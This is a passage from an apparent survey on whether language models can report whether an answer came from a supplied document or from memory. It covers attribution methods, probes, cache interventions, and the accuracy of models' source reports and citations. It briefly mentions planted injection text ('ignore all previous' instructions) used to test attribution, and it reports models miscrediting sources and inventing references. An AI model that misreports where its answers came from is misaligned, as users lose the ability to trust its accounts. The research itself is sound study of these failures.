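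Invented facts also have drawbacks. A model that learns about the museum from brief extra training hasn't learned it the way it learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A model could also score well by labelling every answer about the museum "document" because it doesn't recognise the name, without any record of having used the document.

### Removing parts of the document

With real facts and real documents, researchers can delete text and see whether the answer changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this sentence by sentence. It distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports it. Suppose a page says that a drug failed in a trial, but a model misreads this and writes that the drug worked. One sentence on the page caused the claim,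 but nothing on the page supports it. In the opposite case, a sentence supports an answer that the model recalled from training. Only contributive attribution corresponds to the basing relation.

ContextCite works in three steps:

1. It splits the document into sentences and deletes a random selection of them.
2. It calculates how probable the model's original answer is, given what remains. It repeats this for a number of random selections, often as few as 32.
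3. It fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from which sentences were present. Each sentence gets a weight, and the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a document of 98 sentences. After 32 random deletions, the method traced the answer mainly to two of those sentences.

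We can check the weights by deleting the sentences with the highest ones, which should make the original answer much less probable. On this test, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives in both models the researchers used. One alternative, which summed the model's attention to each sentence, did nearly as well in Llama-3-8B but poorly in Phi-3-mini, so attention alone is an unreliable guide to the source. The researchers also planted malicious instructions in documents, such as an instruction to ignore all previous ones. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, which is strong evidence for the method because the researchers knew the true source.

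If a model answered from memory, no sentence in the document should receive much weight. But low weights don't prove that it answered from memory, because the model may still have used a document that received no weight.

### When either source would have been enough

Overdetermination can arise even within one document. Suppose a page names Canberra as the capital in two sentences. Deleting either one leaves the other, so testing the sentences by deleting one at a time will make it seem that neither mattered.

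Random deletion solves this problem within a document. If each sentence is missing half the time, both are missing in a quarter of the trials. A trial scores 1 if the answer survives and 0 if it does not. The answer always survives when the first sentence is present, but only half the time when it is absent, because it then depends on the second sentence. The first sentence's weight is the difference between these average scores, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the second sentence gets the same weight.

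Memory can't be deleted at random in this way, because it is in the model's parameters on every trial. If memory alone is enough to produce "Canberra", the model still gives that answer after every deletion, and every sentence gets a weight of zero even if the model was reading the page. The table shows how this affects a test that removes the whole document.

| What the page says | What the model recalls | Answer with the page | Answer without it | What removal shows |
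|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | nothing, so it guesses Sydney | Canberra | Sydney | the page was needed |
| nothing relevant | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | the page was not needed |
| Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | the page was not needed |
| Melbourne | Canberra | Melbourne | Canberra | the page was needed |

The second and third rows give the same result, although in the third the model may have copied the word from the page. Replacing that page with one that says "Melbourne" gives the fourth row. This shows whether the model would follow a page that contradicted it, but not whether it copied the word when the page agreed with it.

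A model's probabilities carry more information than its answers. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 70% without the page and 99% with it, the page contributed something. But if the model already gives the answer 99% from memory, as it does for the best-known facts, the page can hardly raise the probability.

Answers are often overdetermined because search tools and training datasets draw on many of the same websites. For some of these answers, "both" may be the only accurate source report. A test that allows only "document" or "memory" should leave such answers out, or it will grade the model against a partly arbitrary answer key.

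### Training a classifier on internal activity

If reading and recalling leave different traces inside a model, a simple classifier, called a probe, might learn to tell them apart. The probe has to learn from examples whose source is already known, so it depends on one of the methods above.

Boer and colleagues built their examples from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. They picked out names in the text and asked the model for each one in three ways, without showing it the passage. If any attempt produced the name, they counted it as known. They then deleted every mention of a known name from its passage, so that the model could complete a sentence like "The river is called" only from memory. They left unknown names in the passage, where the model could read them. From these passages they deleted some other name instead, so that a missing name would not reveal which kind of example it was. This gave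 them between 24,000 and 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the two sources, which was close to plain accuracy here. A linear probe that combined activity from all layers scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first word of the model's answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording only partly revealed the source.

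Without further training, the probe also scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on two other collections of questions. These scores are less impressive than they sound because every question in SQuAD came with a passage that contained the answer, while none in WebQuestions came with a passage. Labeling the source "document" whenever there was a passage would give a perfect score on both.

In a better test, Boer and colleagues paired facts the models knew with irrelevant passages. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory, so it was not just detecting the presence of a passage. They also gave the models passages containing answers the models already knew. Here the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the document, so it was not just detecting whether the model knew the fact. They conclude that models mostly use the document when either source would do. But because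 these answers could have come from either source, there is no independent label to check the 87.1% against.

The probe did worst when the researchers placed the right answer word for word in an unrelated passage. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.541, close to chance. Both had apparently learned in part to detect whether the answer repeated a word from the prompt. The answer's true source is also less certain in this test, because a word in the prompt might influence the model even when the passage is irrelevant.

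The probe's labels were related to errors. When a question required memory but the probe indicated that the model had relied on the irrelevant passage, errors were up to about 70% more frequent. When the passage held the answer but the model relied on memory, errors were about 30% more frequent. The probe would be useful for scoring source reports about short factual answers like those it was trained on. It must be retrained for each model, and it works less well on longer answers that contain no single name to examine.

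### The attribution blind spot

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) address the hardest case, in which the document was also in the model's training data. The output looks the same whether the model read the document or recalled it, but they claim that the model's internal activity carries a signal that distinguishes the two.

Researchers tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 250 short Wikipedia passages for each. Half of the passages were old enough to have been in the training data, and the rest were supposedly too new. Each model continued each passage twice, once with the full passage in its prompt and once without it. At each of several layers, the researchers subtracted one internal state from the other and reduced the difference to a single number. They then trained a classifier on these numbers to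 tell old passages from new ones. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. Standard likelihood-based methods, which use the probability a model assigns to the text, had AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.60.

The classifier had to predict whether a passage was in the training data. This does not show whether the model read its answer or recalled it, because a model may read a document it has already seen in training and may draw on memory when it reads a new one. The researchers acknowledge that they never established which the model did, and that their method cannot certify the source of any single answer.

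The signal may also reflect the age of the passages, which shows in their text, rather than whether the model was trained on them. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined the same dataset, WikiMIA, as part of a critique of membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. They trained a classifier on word counts alone, without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of the old passages while mislabelling only 5% of the new ones. Just checking whether a passage mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% at the same error rate. *FiMMIA* (2025) found similar flaws in most of the recent datasets it checked. A language model's internal activity reflects the words and dates it is processing, so a classifier trained on that activity could learn to recognise recent text.

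The labels may also be wrong. Yu and colleagues date the new passages to after February 2018, while Das and colleagues date them to after the start of 2023. All nine models came out in 2024, so if the earlier date is right, they very probably trained on many of the "unseen" passages. Even if the later date is right, they may have trained on some.

Yu and colleagues replaced the new passages with others closer in topic to the old ones, and the AUC changed by less than 0.06 in three models. This makes topic an unlikely explanation, but the replacements were also new, so their newness could still explain the result. They also repeated the experiment with excerpts from books and got AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97. According to Das and colleagues, the "unseen" books in that dataset all came out in 2023 or later, and word counts alone reach an AUC of 0.914 on it.

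On a third dataset, MIMIR, the signal disappeared, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.55. The pattern across the datasets fits a simple explanation, that the method works when the seen and unseen texts differ in age and fails otherwise. Yu and colleagues instead say the MIMIR comparison is confounded because its seen and unseen texts come from different collections. That is hard to accept, because such a difference should give a classifier something extra to detect and so raise its score.

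The comparison with likelihood also overstates the new method's advantage. A simpler classifier, trained on the model's internal activity while it processed the passage, without comparing the two conditions, had an average AUC of 0.762. The full method averaged 0.836 and did worse than the simpler classifier on both Llama models. Most of the signal is therefore available from the passage alone. The study shows that internal activity separates these two groups of passages better than likelihood does, but its figures don't measure how accurately the method detects whether a model read or recalled an answer.

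### Scoring the reports

Once the true sources are known, a researcher can calculate the percentage of reports that are right, but this score can mislead if the model gives one report more often than the other. Suppose 100 answers came from a document and 100 came from memory. The model labels 90 of the document-based answers "document", but it also gives that label to 60 of the memory-based answers. Its accuracy is 90% on the document-based answers but 65% overall, because it is right 90 + 40 = 130 times out of 200.

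The model output "document" in 150 of 200 cases (75%). Choosing "document" at random at that rate would correctly identify about 75 of the 100 document-based answers, without any information about their source. Most of the 90% therefore reflects a bias towards "document".

Psychologists use d′ (d-prime), a measure from signal detection theory, to separate the ability to tell two cases apart from bias. The theory assumes that each answer produces an internal signal, which is stronger on average for document-based answers. The signals vary, so they form two overlapping bell curves, one for document-based answers and one for the rest. The standard version assumes the curves are equally wide. The model outputs "document" when the signal exceeds a threshold, so a low threshold produces many "document" reports, both right and wrong. The measure d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves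 in standard deviations, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

To calculate it, the researcher converts each rate of "document" reports into standard deviations with the function z, the inverse of the cumulative bell curve:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.60) = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

A model that could not tell the sources apart would have a d′ of 0. Suppose a second model says "document" for 70 of the document-based answers and 30 of the memory-based ones. Its d′ is 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.05, so it can tell the sources apart about as well as the first model. It correctly labels 20 fewer of the document-based answers because, unlike the first model, it has no bias.

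Bias also affects how far a user should trust each report. The first model's "document" reports are right 90 times out of 150 (60%), and its "memory" reports are right 40 times out of 50 (80%). These percentages depend on the share of answers that came from each source, and so does overall accuracy. If 95% of the answers came from documents, the same model would be right 87.5% of the time overall, while always reporting "document" would be right 95% of the time. An overall accuracy figure therefore means little without the mix of sources and the rate of correct reports for each.

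### What an observer could work out

A d′ above zero shows that a model's reports carry some information about the source, but the model may have got that information from text that anyone can read. For example, an observer who sees a passage in the prompt containing the exact answer will guess "document" and usually be right. Many philosophers and researchers therefore speak of introspection only when the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer could not get from its visible behaviour. The usual test is whether the model's reports are more accurate than such an observer's guesses.

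For source reports, the observer could be another model, or a simple classifier, given the same prompt and answer. Boer and colleagues' text-only classifiers could serve as this observer. They scored about two-thirds from the wording of the passages, so a model whose source reports were right 65% of the time on that dataset would have shown no privileged access.

*Looking Inward* (Felix Binder and colleagues, 2024) tested for privileged access by training one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's. If both have the same information about the first model's past behaviour and the first still predicts itself better, it seems to have used something the second lacks. According to Atkinson and colleagues, models trained to predict themselves did outperform the others. Kadavath and colleagues used similar logic when they compared the confidence of two models.

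The main reply is that a model resembles itself more closely than it resembles any other model. Two models trained on much the same text will share many habits, so each can predict the other from its own. When a model predicts itself, the match is perfect. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested this in 2025 with models' judgements about language, and found that similarity between models largely explained why a model's own reports described it better than other models' reports did.

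This reply makes a model's win over one dissimilar observer weak evidence of privileged access, though it doesn't prove that models lack such access. A stronger test would use a range of observers, including close relatives of the model such as another version from the same training process. If prediction improves steadily with similarity to the model, and the model's own score continues the trend, similarity is enough to explain that score. A score well above the trend would be harder to explain by similarity alone.

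A second paper by Song and colleagues, with the philosopher Harvey Lederman, applied the criticism to reports of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had considered whether a model that infers its own temperature is introspecting. A high temperature could make the model's text erratic, and the erratic text could lead the model to report a high temperature. The setting would then have caused the report, but another reader of the text could draw the same conclusion. Song and colleagues argue that this causal link is not enough, because introspection requires privileged self-access. A model that labels an answer "document" because it can see the answer in the prompt would not meet that requirement either.

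### Shared computation as a test

Atkinson and colleagues propose looking inside the model for evidence that a report and the behaviour it describes have a common cause. They call a report faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. A faithful report can be ungrounded, because the model could have learned the behaviour and the description separately. They use "introspection" only for reports that are both faithful and grounded.

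In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 characters with random tastes. The model saw many choices but no statement of the tastes behind them. The researchers used its later choices to work out the weights it was applying, and asked it in separate conversations to state those weights. After 1,000 training steps, its choices already matched the characters' tastes well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its stated weights correlated only 0.25 with the ones it used. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model became able to describe its choices only late in training, and it was never trained to describe them.

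The researchers then used these two stages of training as starting points for 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned to choose well for the same new character, but only the one built on the later stage described its choices accurately. For every model, the researchers estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. They compared the two sets with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the patterns match and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the models that described their choices accurately and 0.08 in the others.

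These estimates are approximate, so the researchers also checked them by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share. This supports the idea that in these models the same components are used for both the choice and the report.

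This test can be used without understanding the report or checking whether it is true. But it separates groups of models better than individual ones. The similarity scores varied widely among the faithful models, with a standard deviation of 0.26, and overlapped with those of the unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues say that a high score is good evidence of faithfulness, but a low one is only weak evidence against it. All the faithful models also shared one starting point and all the unfaithful ones another, which may explain part of the difference between the groups. The tastes were simple weighted sums of five features, and the researchers compared only small add-ons to the model, not the rest of the network.

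A model may score low because it is a correct confabulator, meaning that it reports its weights accurately but through a process unrelated to its choices. Similarly, a model asked for its source might answer "document" whenever its prompt contains one. It would be right every time in a test where every document was used. To detect this, researchers need cases in which the visible text doesn't match the real source. For example, the prompt can include an irrelevant document while the model answers from memory, or researchers can use a cache transplant, which moves the model's stored internal state from one prompt to another.

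## Can a model report whether it used a document or its memory?

A model's answer usually shows whether it used a document or its memory if the two contradict each other. If they agree, a user can't tell from the answer and can only ask the model. Researchers have studied contradictions for years and know a good deal about what makes a model follow a document. Their findings are also relevant to the model's reports, because a model asked for its source could guess from the same clues an outside observer would use.

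### What decides which source wins

Early studies of what models do when a passage contradicts their memory gave very different results. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct names in passages with wrong ones, and seven models ignored the altered passages about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages that argued for a wrong answer, and the models adopted it about 96% of the time. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) also found that models rarely kept their remembered answer, and that they preferred passages written by a language model to passages found by search.

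Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tries to reconcile such results by distinguishing three situations:

- If the model sees only a contradicting document, the coherence of the document matters most.
- If the model has already given its own answer in the conversation, it matters most how well known the fact is.
- If the instruction says which source to use, the instruction matters most.

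On this account, Longpre's passages were less coherent than Xie's. Replacing only the name "Paris" with "Tokyo" on a page about Paris makes Tokyo the capital of France but leaves the capital on the Seine. The explanation is plausible, but the two studies were done years apart with different models, and Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence directly.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, offer better evidence, because they wrote plausible and implausible contradictions for the same questions. For example, a plausible passage might attribute the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to the planet's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge. It gave the answer in its memory 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction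 was plausible. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found a similar pattern with passages from a real search. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when they moved a date in the passages by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years.

Jeripity Venkata tested how much a fact's fame matters by asking five models 450 questions, mostly about films and books, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. Given a one-sentence false document and nothing else, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it at least 97% of the time, whether the subject was famous or obscure. In a second version, each model answered the question before seeing the document. GPT-5.5 then followed the document 94.6% of the time for obscure subjects but 71.0% for famous ones. Llama 4 Maverick went from 84.6% to 53.8%, while Gemini hardly changed. The second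 version also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may explain part of the overall drop. But the warning was the same for every question, so it can't easily explain why fame made a difference.

Page views are only a rough guide to what a model knows. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead sampled 100 answers to each question, using 20 different wordings, to distinguish a model that consistently gives one answer from one that alternates between two. Giving the models documents that contained the right answer made consistent, correct answers more common in all nine models. But the document features that helped correct a consistently wrong answer differed from those that helped in other cases.

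Instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. When told to use only the document, all five models did so almost every time. When the models were told to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document only 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but Llama followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. GPT-5.2 was much worse at resisting the document in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, possibly because it was given whole passages there instead of single sentences. Memory can also interfere when a model is told to use only the passage. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 did about 31 percentage points worse when the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than when the two agreed. Conflict made little difference when the task was just to copy a sentence.

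A document can displace a model's memory even without contradicting it. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) examined 200 questions about invented creatures that Llama 3.1-70B could answer on its own but got wrong after reading extra information. In 93.5% of them, the model relied only on the document, although it was told to use its own knowledge as well. In *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025), however, models relied on memory more often as the contradicting text grew longer.

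### The key-value cache

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, edited a model's key-value cache to study how the model produces its source report. At each layer, a model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in the cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to decide how much weight to give each earlier token, then combines their values in those proportions.

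The keys and values a model caches for a token depend on the text before it as well as the token itself. The words "What is the capital of France?" produce different cache entries after a document about France than after one about Canada. Researchers can therefore keep the words of a conversation fixed while changing the cached record of how the model processed them.

Afendulev and colleagues tested three explanations of the source report:

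1. The model re-reads the document when someone asks about the source.
2. It judges whether its answer fits what it knows.
3. It reads a trace that it left in the cache while answering.

They started with 155 candidate facts of eight kinds, such as capitals, chemical symbols and the authors of books. They tested two OLMo and two Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model saw a one-sentence document and a question, with an instruction to use the document if it was relevant, even against its own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from memory. It then had to say whether the source of its answer was "context", meaning the document, or "knowledge". For France, the expected results were:

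| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The table counts against the simplest form of the second explanation. "Paris" fits the model's knowledge equally well in the first, third and fourth rows, but the model's report changes. All the documents for a fact had the same number of tokens, so the question and answer were always at the same positions and the researchers could copy cache entries between conversations.

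### One answer, four interventions

The first intervention changes the document after the model has answered. The model reads that the capital of France is Tokyo and answers "Tokyo". The researchers then delete the document from the cache, or replace it with a sentence about Canada, before asking for the source. The model still reports "context". Similarly, if the model answered "Paris" after reading about Canada, inserting "The capital of France is Paris" does not change its report from "knowledge". Across all four models, these edits changed 0% of the reports. The models could still quote the replacement document when asked, so they had registered it. Re-reading the document therefore cannot fully explain how the models report their source.

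The second intervention transplants the cache entries for the question and answer from one conversation into another. In the first conversation, the document says that Paris is the capital, and the model answers "Paris" and reports "context". In the second, the document is about snow, and the model answers "Paris" and reports "knowledge". When the researchers copy the entries from the first conversation into the second, the model reports "context", even though the text of the second conversation is unchanged. Transplants like this changed 100% of the reports in all four models, in both directions. Copying entries between conversations of the same type changed none.

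The answer and the document stay the same, so the change in the report must come from something the model stored while it processed the question and answer. An observer who read the second conversation would conclude that "Paris" came from memory, because a sentence about snow can't supply it. The model's report differs only because someone altered its internal state. Without such a change, the observer could match the model's reports just by checking whether the document answers the question. The experiment therefore shows that the report draws on internal information, but not that this makes it more accurate than an observer's guess.

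For the third intervention, the researchers looked for the part of the cache that carries the trace. They took the average difference between the values stored with a supporting document and those stored with an irrelevant one, and added or subtracted a multiple α of it:

V′ = V ± α × (average V with a supporting document − average V with an irrelevant one)

They calculated the difference from some kinds of fact and tested it on others, using only the two smaller models. In the conversation where the model has read that the capital is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", subtracting the difference makes it report "knowledge", although it can still repeat its answer and quote the document. With α at 3, this method reversed between 98.9% and 100% of reports, depending on the model and document. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

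A change three times the natural difference could have effects that the natural difference doesn't. At the natural size (α = 1), the method reversed between 0% and 43% of reports. The researchers therefore ran a second test without any amplification. Each stored value has a component along the direction of the average difference. They found similar directions for the keys and copied only these components from one "Paris" conversation to the other. This changed 97.9% of reports in OLMo and 100% in Qwen. When they transplanted everything except these components, only 1.1% and 0% changed. When they instead held back a different set of components, chosen to cover a similar share of the difference, the transplant remained almost fully effective. In these two models, a small part of the cache accounts for nearly all of the effect.

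The fourth intervention applies the same value directions while the model is still answering. For example, if the document gives the answer as Tokyo and the model is told to use the document, steering towards memory makes it answer "Paris" instead. With α at 2, this switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's. Steering towards the document, despite an instruction that it might be wrong, switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's. Random directions switched about 4% at most, except in the test of steering OLMo towards the document, where they switched 24%. These effects are large for this kind of experiment. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) switched off 12 neurons thought to hold back copying in a small model, Phi-1.5, and only 0.4% of its answers moved from memory to the document.

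The fourth result suggests that the model's report of its source and its choice of source have partly the same cause. This is close to what Atkinson and colleagues require of a grounded report. But steering affected the choice less reliably than the report, so their causes are not identical.

### Whether the document had the answer, or whether the model used it

The trace might record that the model used the document, or only that the document contained the answer. In the second case, the model would report "context" whenever the document gives Paris as the capital, even if the model had recalled the answer from memory instead of using the document.

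Several details fit the second possibility. In three of the four models, transplanting only the question entries changed 75% to 100% of the reports, while transplanting only the answer entries changed 3% or fewer. In the larger OLMo model, transplanting only the question entries turned every "context" report into "knowledge", but only 30% of "knowledge" reports into "context". Changing all the "knowledge" reports required transplanting both sets of entries. So in most of the models, much of the trace is in place before the model writes its answer. That is early for a record of use, although a model may choose its source while it reads the question. The steering result is consistent with both possibilities, since a signal that the page contains the answer would naturally lead a model to use the page.

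Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two by keeping the sentence about Tokyo in the prompt and telling the model either to use the document or to prefer its own knowledge. They selected facts for which it answered "Tokyo" in the first case and "Paris" in the second, and calculated a new direction from the difference between the two cases. To remove the effect of the instruction, they subtracted the difference that the same two instructions made with an irrelevant document. When they applied the new direction to the answer entries, it changed reports after a false document from "context" to "knowledge" in 100% of cases in Qwen and 72% in OLMo. It hardly ever made Qwen report "context" after an irrelevant document. But "Tokyo" and "Paris" are also different answers, and only one appears in the document. The researchers conclude that neither direction isolates use of the document.

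To settle the question, researchers would need to test a model that reads "Paris" on the page but takes the answer from memory. Both sources give the same answer, so the researchers need a measure of which one the model used that doesn't rely on its report. Abbas and colleagues show how hard it is to find one. Their best scores compared the model's predictions with and without the passages, at the exact word in question. For Qwen2.5-7B, this comparison detected answers from memory with an AUC of 0.776, but the AUC fell to 0.651 among facts that the model could state without the passages. The score mostly detected what the model knew, which is a poor guide to what it used. When the researchers edited the passages for the 220 facts it could state without them, the model followed the edited version for 191.

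The 100% figures don't measure how often reports are right, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only conversations in which both the answer and the report were as expected. They usually kept 92% to 100% of conversations, but only about 81% for one model with irrelevant documents, mainly because it sometimes refused to answer. This filter makes sense for studying how a report changes. The expected report for a document that says "Paris" is also an assumption, since the model knows the answer from memory too. The researchers used only one wording of the source question, and the model could not answer "both". They repeated the first two interventions with paragraphs from Wikipedia, and transplants changed 97% to 100% of those reports, so the effect does not depend on the one-sentence documents.

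### How accurate source reports are

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring accuracy, although most of its tests of leading models used suggestions from a user instead of documents. A typical prompt included a suggested answer and a remark that the user was unsure of it. The model had to end its reply by naming any supplied information that its answer depended on, or by stating that there was none. The researchers then asked the same question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four attempts. They counted it as having no influence if the model had not adopted it, or gave that answer in at least three of the attempts.

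Each model's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of how often it credited a suggestion that had influenced it and how often it left out one that had not. Random reports score 0.50. The eleven leading commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited suggestions without influence | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
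| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5 mini have nearly the same score but fail in different ways. The statistic d′ measures how well a model distinguishes cases where the user deserves credit from cases where the user doesn't, separately from how readily it gives credit. Calculated from the table, d′ is about 0.9 for GPT-5.5, 0.8 for Claude and 0.2 for GPT-5 mini. These values are approximate because the percentages are rounded and Claude had only 126 influential cases. They suggest that Claude distinguishes the cases nearly as well as GPT-5.5 but is far more reluctant to credit the user. GPT-5 mini gives credit readily but barely distinguishes the cases.

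This reluctance also depends on where the information comes from. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, never credited an influential suggestion from a user. When the same answers came from a web search tool, it credited 94% of the influential ones, but also 49% of those that had no influence. It seems to name tools and not users, regardless of what produced the answer. On longer passages that argued for wrong answers to science questions, its balanced accuracy in reporting whether the passage had influenced it was 0.66, and it often credited a passage that had made no difference.

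These low scores depend partly on how "use" is defined. If a page says that Paris is the capital of France and the model reports that it used the page, Afendulev and colleagues count the report as expected. Zhou and colleagues would count it as a false credit, because the model would have answered "Paris" anyway, though they acknowledge that their test measures whether the answer depends on the information, and that a model may have used information it didn't need. Qwen may therefore have read the answer from some of the tool results it was marked wrong for crediting. The omissions are errors under either definition, because a model that adopts an answer it would hardly ever have given otherwise is wrong to claim that it relied on nothing.

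Training can improve these reports considerably. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on its own replies, after correcting only the final statement about what it had relied on. Its balanced accuracy in reporting whether it had relied on a user's suggestion rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When they shuffled the corrections among the replies, accuracy stayed at 0.50, so the gain did not come from learning the format. The trained model scored 0.77 even when its answer agreed with the suggestion, where agreement alone doesn't show whether the model relied on it.

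A model could achieve some of this improvement by judging whether it would have known the answer on its own, much as Kadavath's models learned to do, and the researchers do not claim that it introspects. The improvement also did not always extend to kinds of sources missing from the training. Training on user suggestions alone lowered Qwen's score on tool results from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or no source. Training on four kinds of information helped with some kinds it had not seen, but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model.

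In ordinary retrieval, a model can credit the right source most of the time without knowing which source it used. Abbas and colleagues edited dates and numbers in retrieved passages and checked which version the models gave. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory, so a model that always credited the passages would have been right for at least 84% of them. The larger models nearly always attached a citation even to answers from memory. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave a more useful answer that included both the number from the edited passage and the number it remembered, and objected that the passage seemed to be wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version did this once.

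## Can a model name what it learned a fact from?

If a model correctly reports that it answered from memory, the user doesn't know which text the memory came from. Ordinary training keeps no record of the source, but a model can still write a convincing reference because references follow an easily imitated pattern of a few surnames common in the field, a title that restates the claim, a journal and a year.

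*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects earlier studies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard, in which up to 91.4% of the references were invented and 24% to 46% of the real ones were wrongly attributed. The researchers also asked GPT-4.1, without search, to answer questions about scientific papers and name the paper behind each answer. Its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but none of its citations matched the right paper.

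GPT-4.1 did better on questions based on Wikipedia, where 23% of its citations supported the claim. Wikipedia titles are easier to guess, since most are the name of the subject. After some training in the format, a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters named the right article for 59.6% of trivia questions, but answered only 34.7% of them correctly. It often named the right article without knowing the answer, so in those cases it can't have been citing where it learned the answer. A similar thing happens when models are given search results. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote.

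### Three claims about a training text

Suppose a model states that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and names a guidebook as its source. This could mean that the guidebook supports the date, that it was in the training data, or that it is why the model gives that date. One of these can be true when another is false. A guidebook printed last month may give the right date, but it can't have been in the training data of a model trained a year ago. An older guidebook may have been in the training data without affecting the answer, because thousands of other texts give the same date. A page about other events in Sydney in 1932 might make the model more likely to give that year, even if the page doesn't mention the bridge.

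| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The text supports the fact | a reader finds the fact in it |
| The text was in the training data | a search of the training data finds it |
| The text caused the model to hold the fact | the same model, trained without the text, no longer states the fact |

The causal claim, that the model learned a fact from a particular text, answers the question "Where did you learn that?", but it is the hardest to establish. If thousands of pages repeat the fact, the model may not have learned it from any one of them, and the accurate answer is then "from many texts".

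Some research has merged these claims. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced a benchmark for fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples behind a model's claim. For real facts, according to *TRAK* (2023), researchers train a model further on Wikipedia abstracts and select the facts it gets right only after this training. They count the abstracts that state a fact as its correct sources, which assumes that the model learned the fact from them. The benchmark also includes invented facts. The researchers wrote the training examples for these themselves, so they knew which examples had taught the model each fact.

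### Was the text in the training data?

Anyone who has the training data can search it. OLMoTrace, which Huang and colleagues describe, takes a model's output and finds word-for-word matches among trillions of tokens of training text within moments. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the passage influenced the answer. A reader can also check whether the passage supports the claim. *NanoKnow* (2026) mentions OLMoTrace among the existing methods but calls finding where a model learned a fact "an open research question".

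Most commercial developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to rely on membership inference, which works from the model alone. Most methods use likelihood, on the theory that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. Many tests of these methods have the flaw that Das and colleagues found, a difference in age or style between the seen and unseen texts.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by repeating a late stage of a real model's training, covering 50 billion tokens, with a small part of the text replaced. The model was OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and the order in which the model saw it. The researchers made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and how predictable the model already found them, and inserted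 one document from each pair, chosen at random. They used the institute's own model for comparison, since it had seen the same data in the same order without the insertions.

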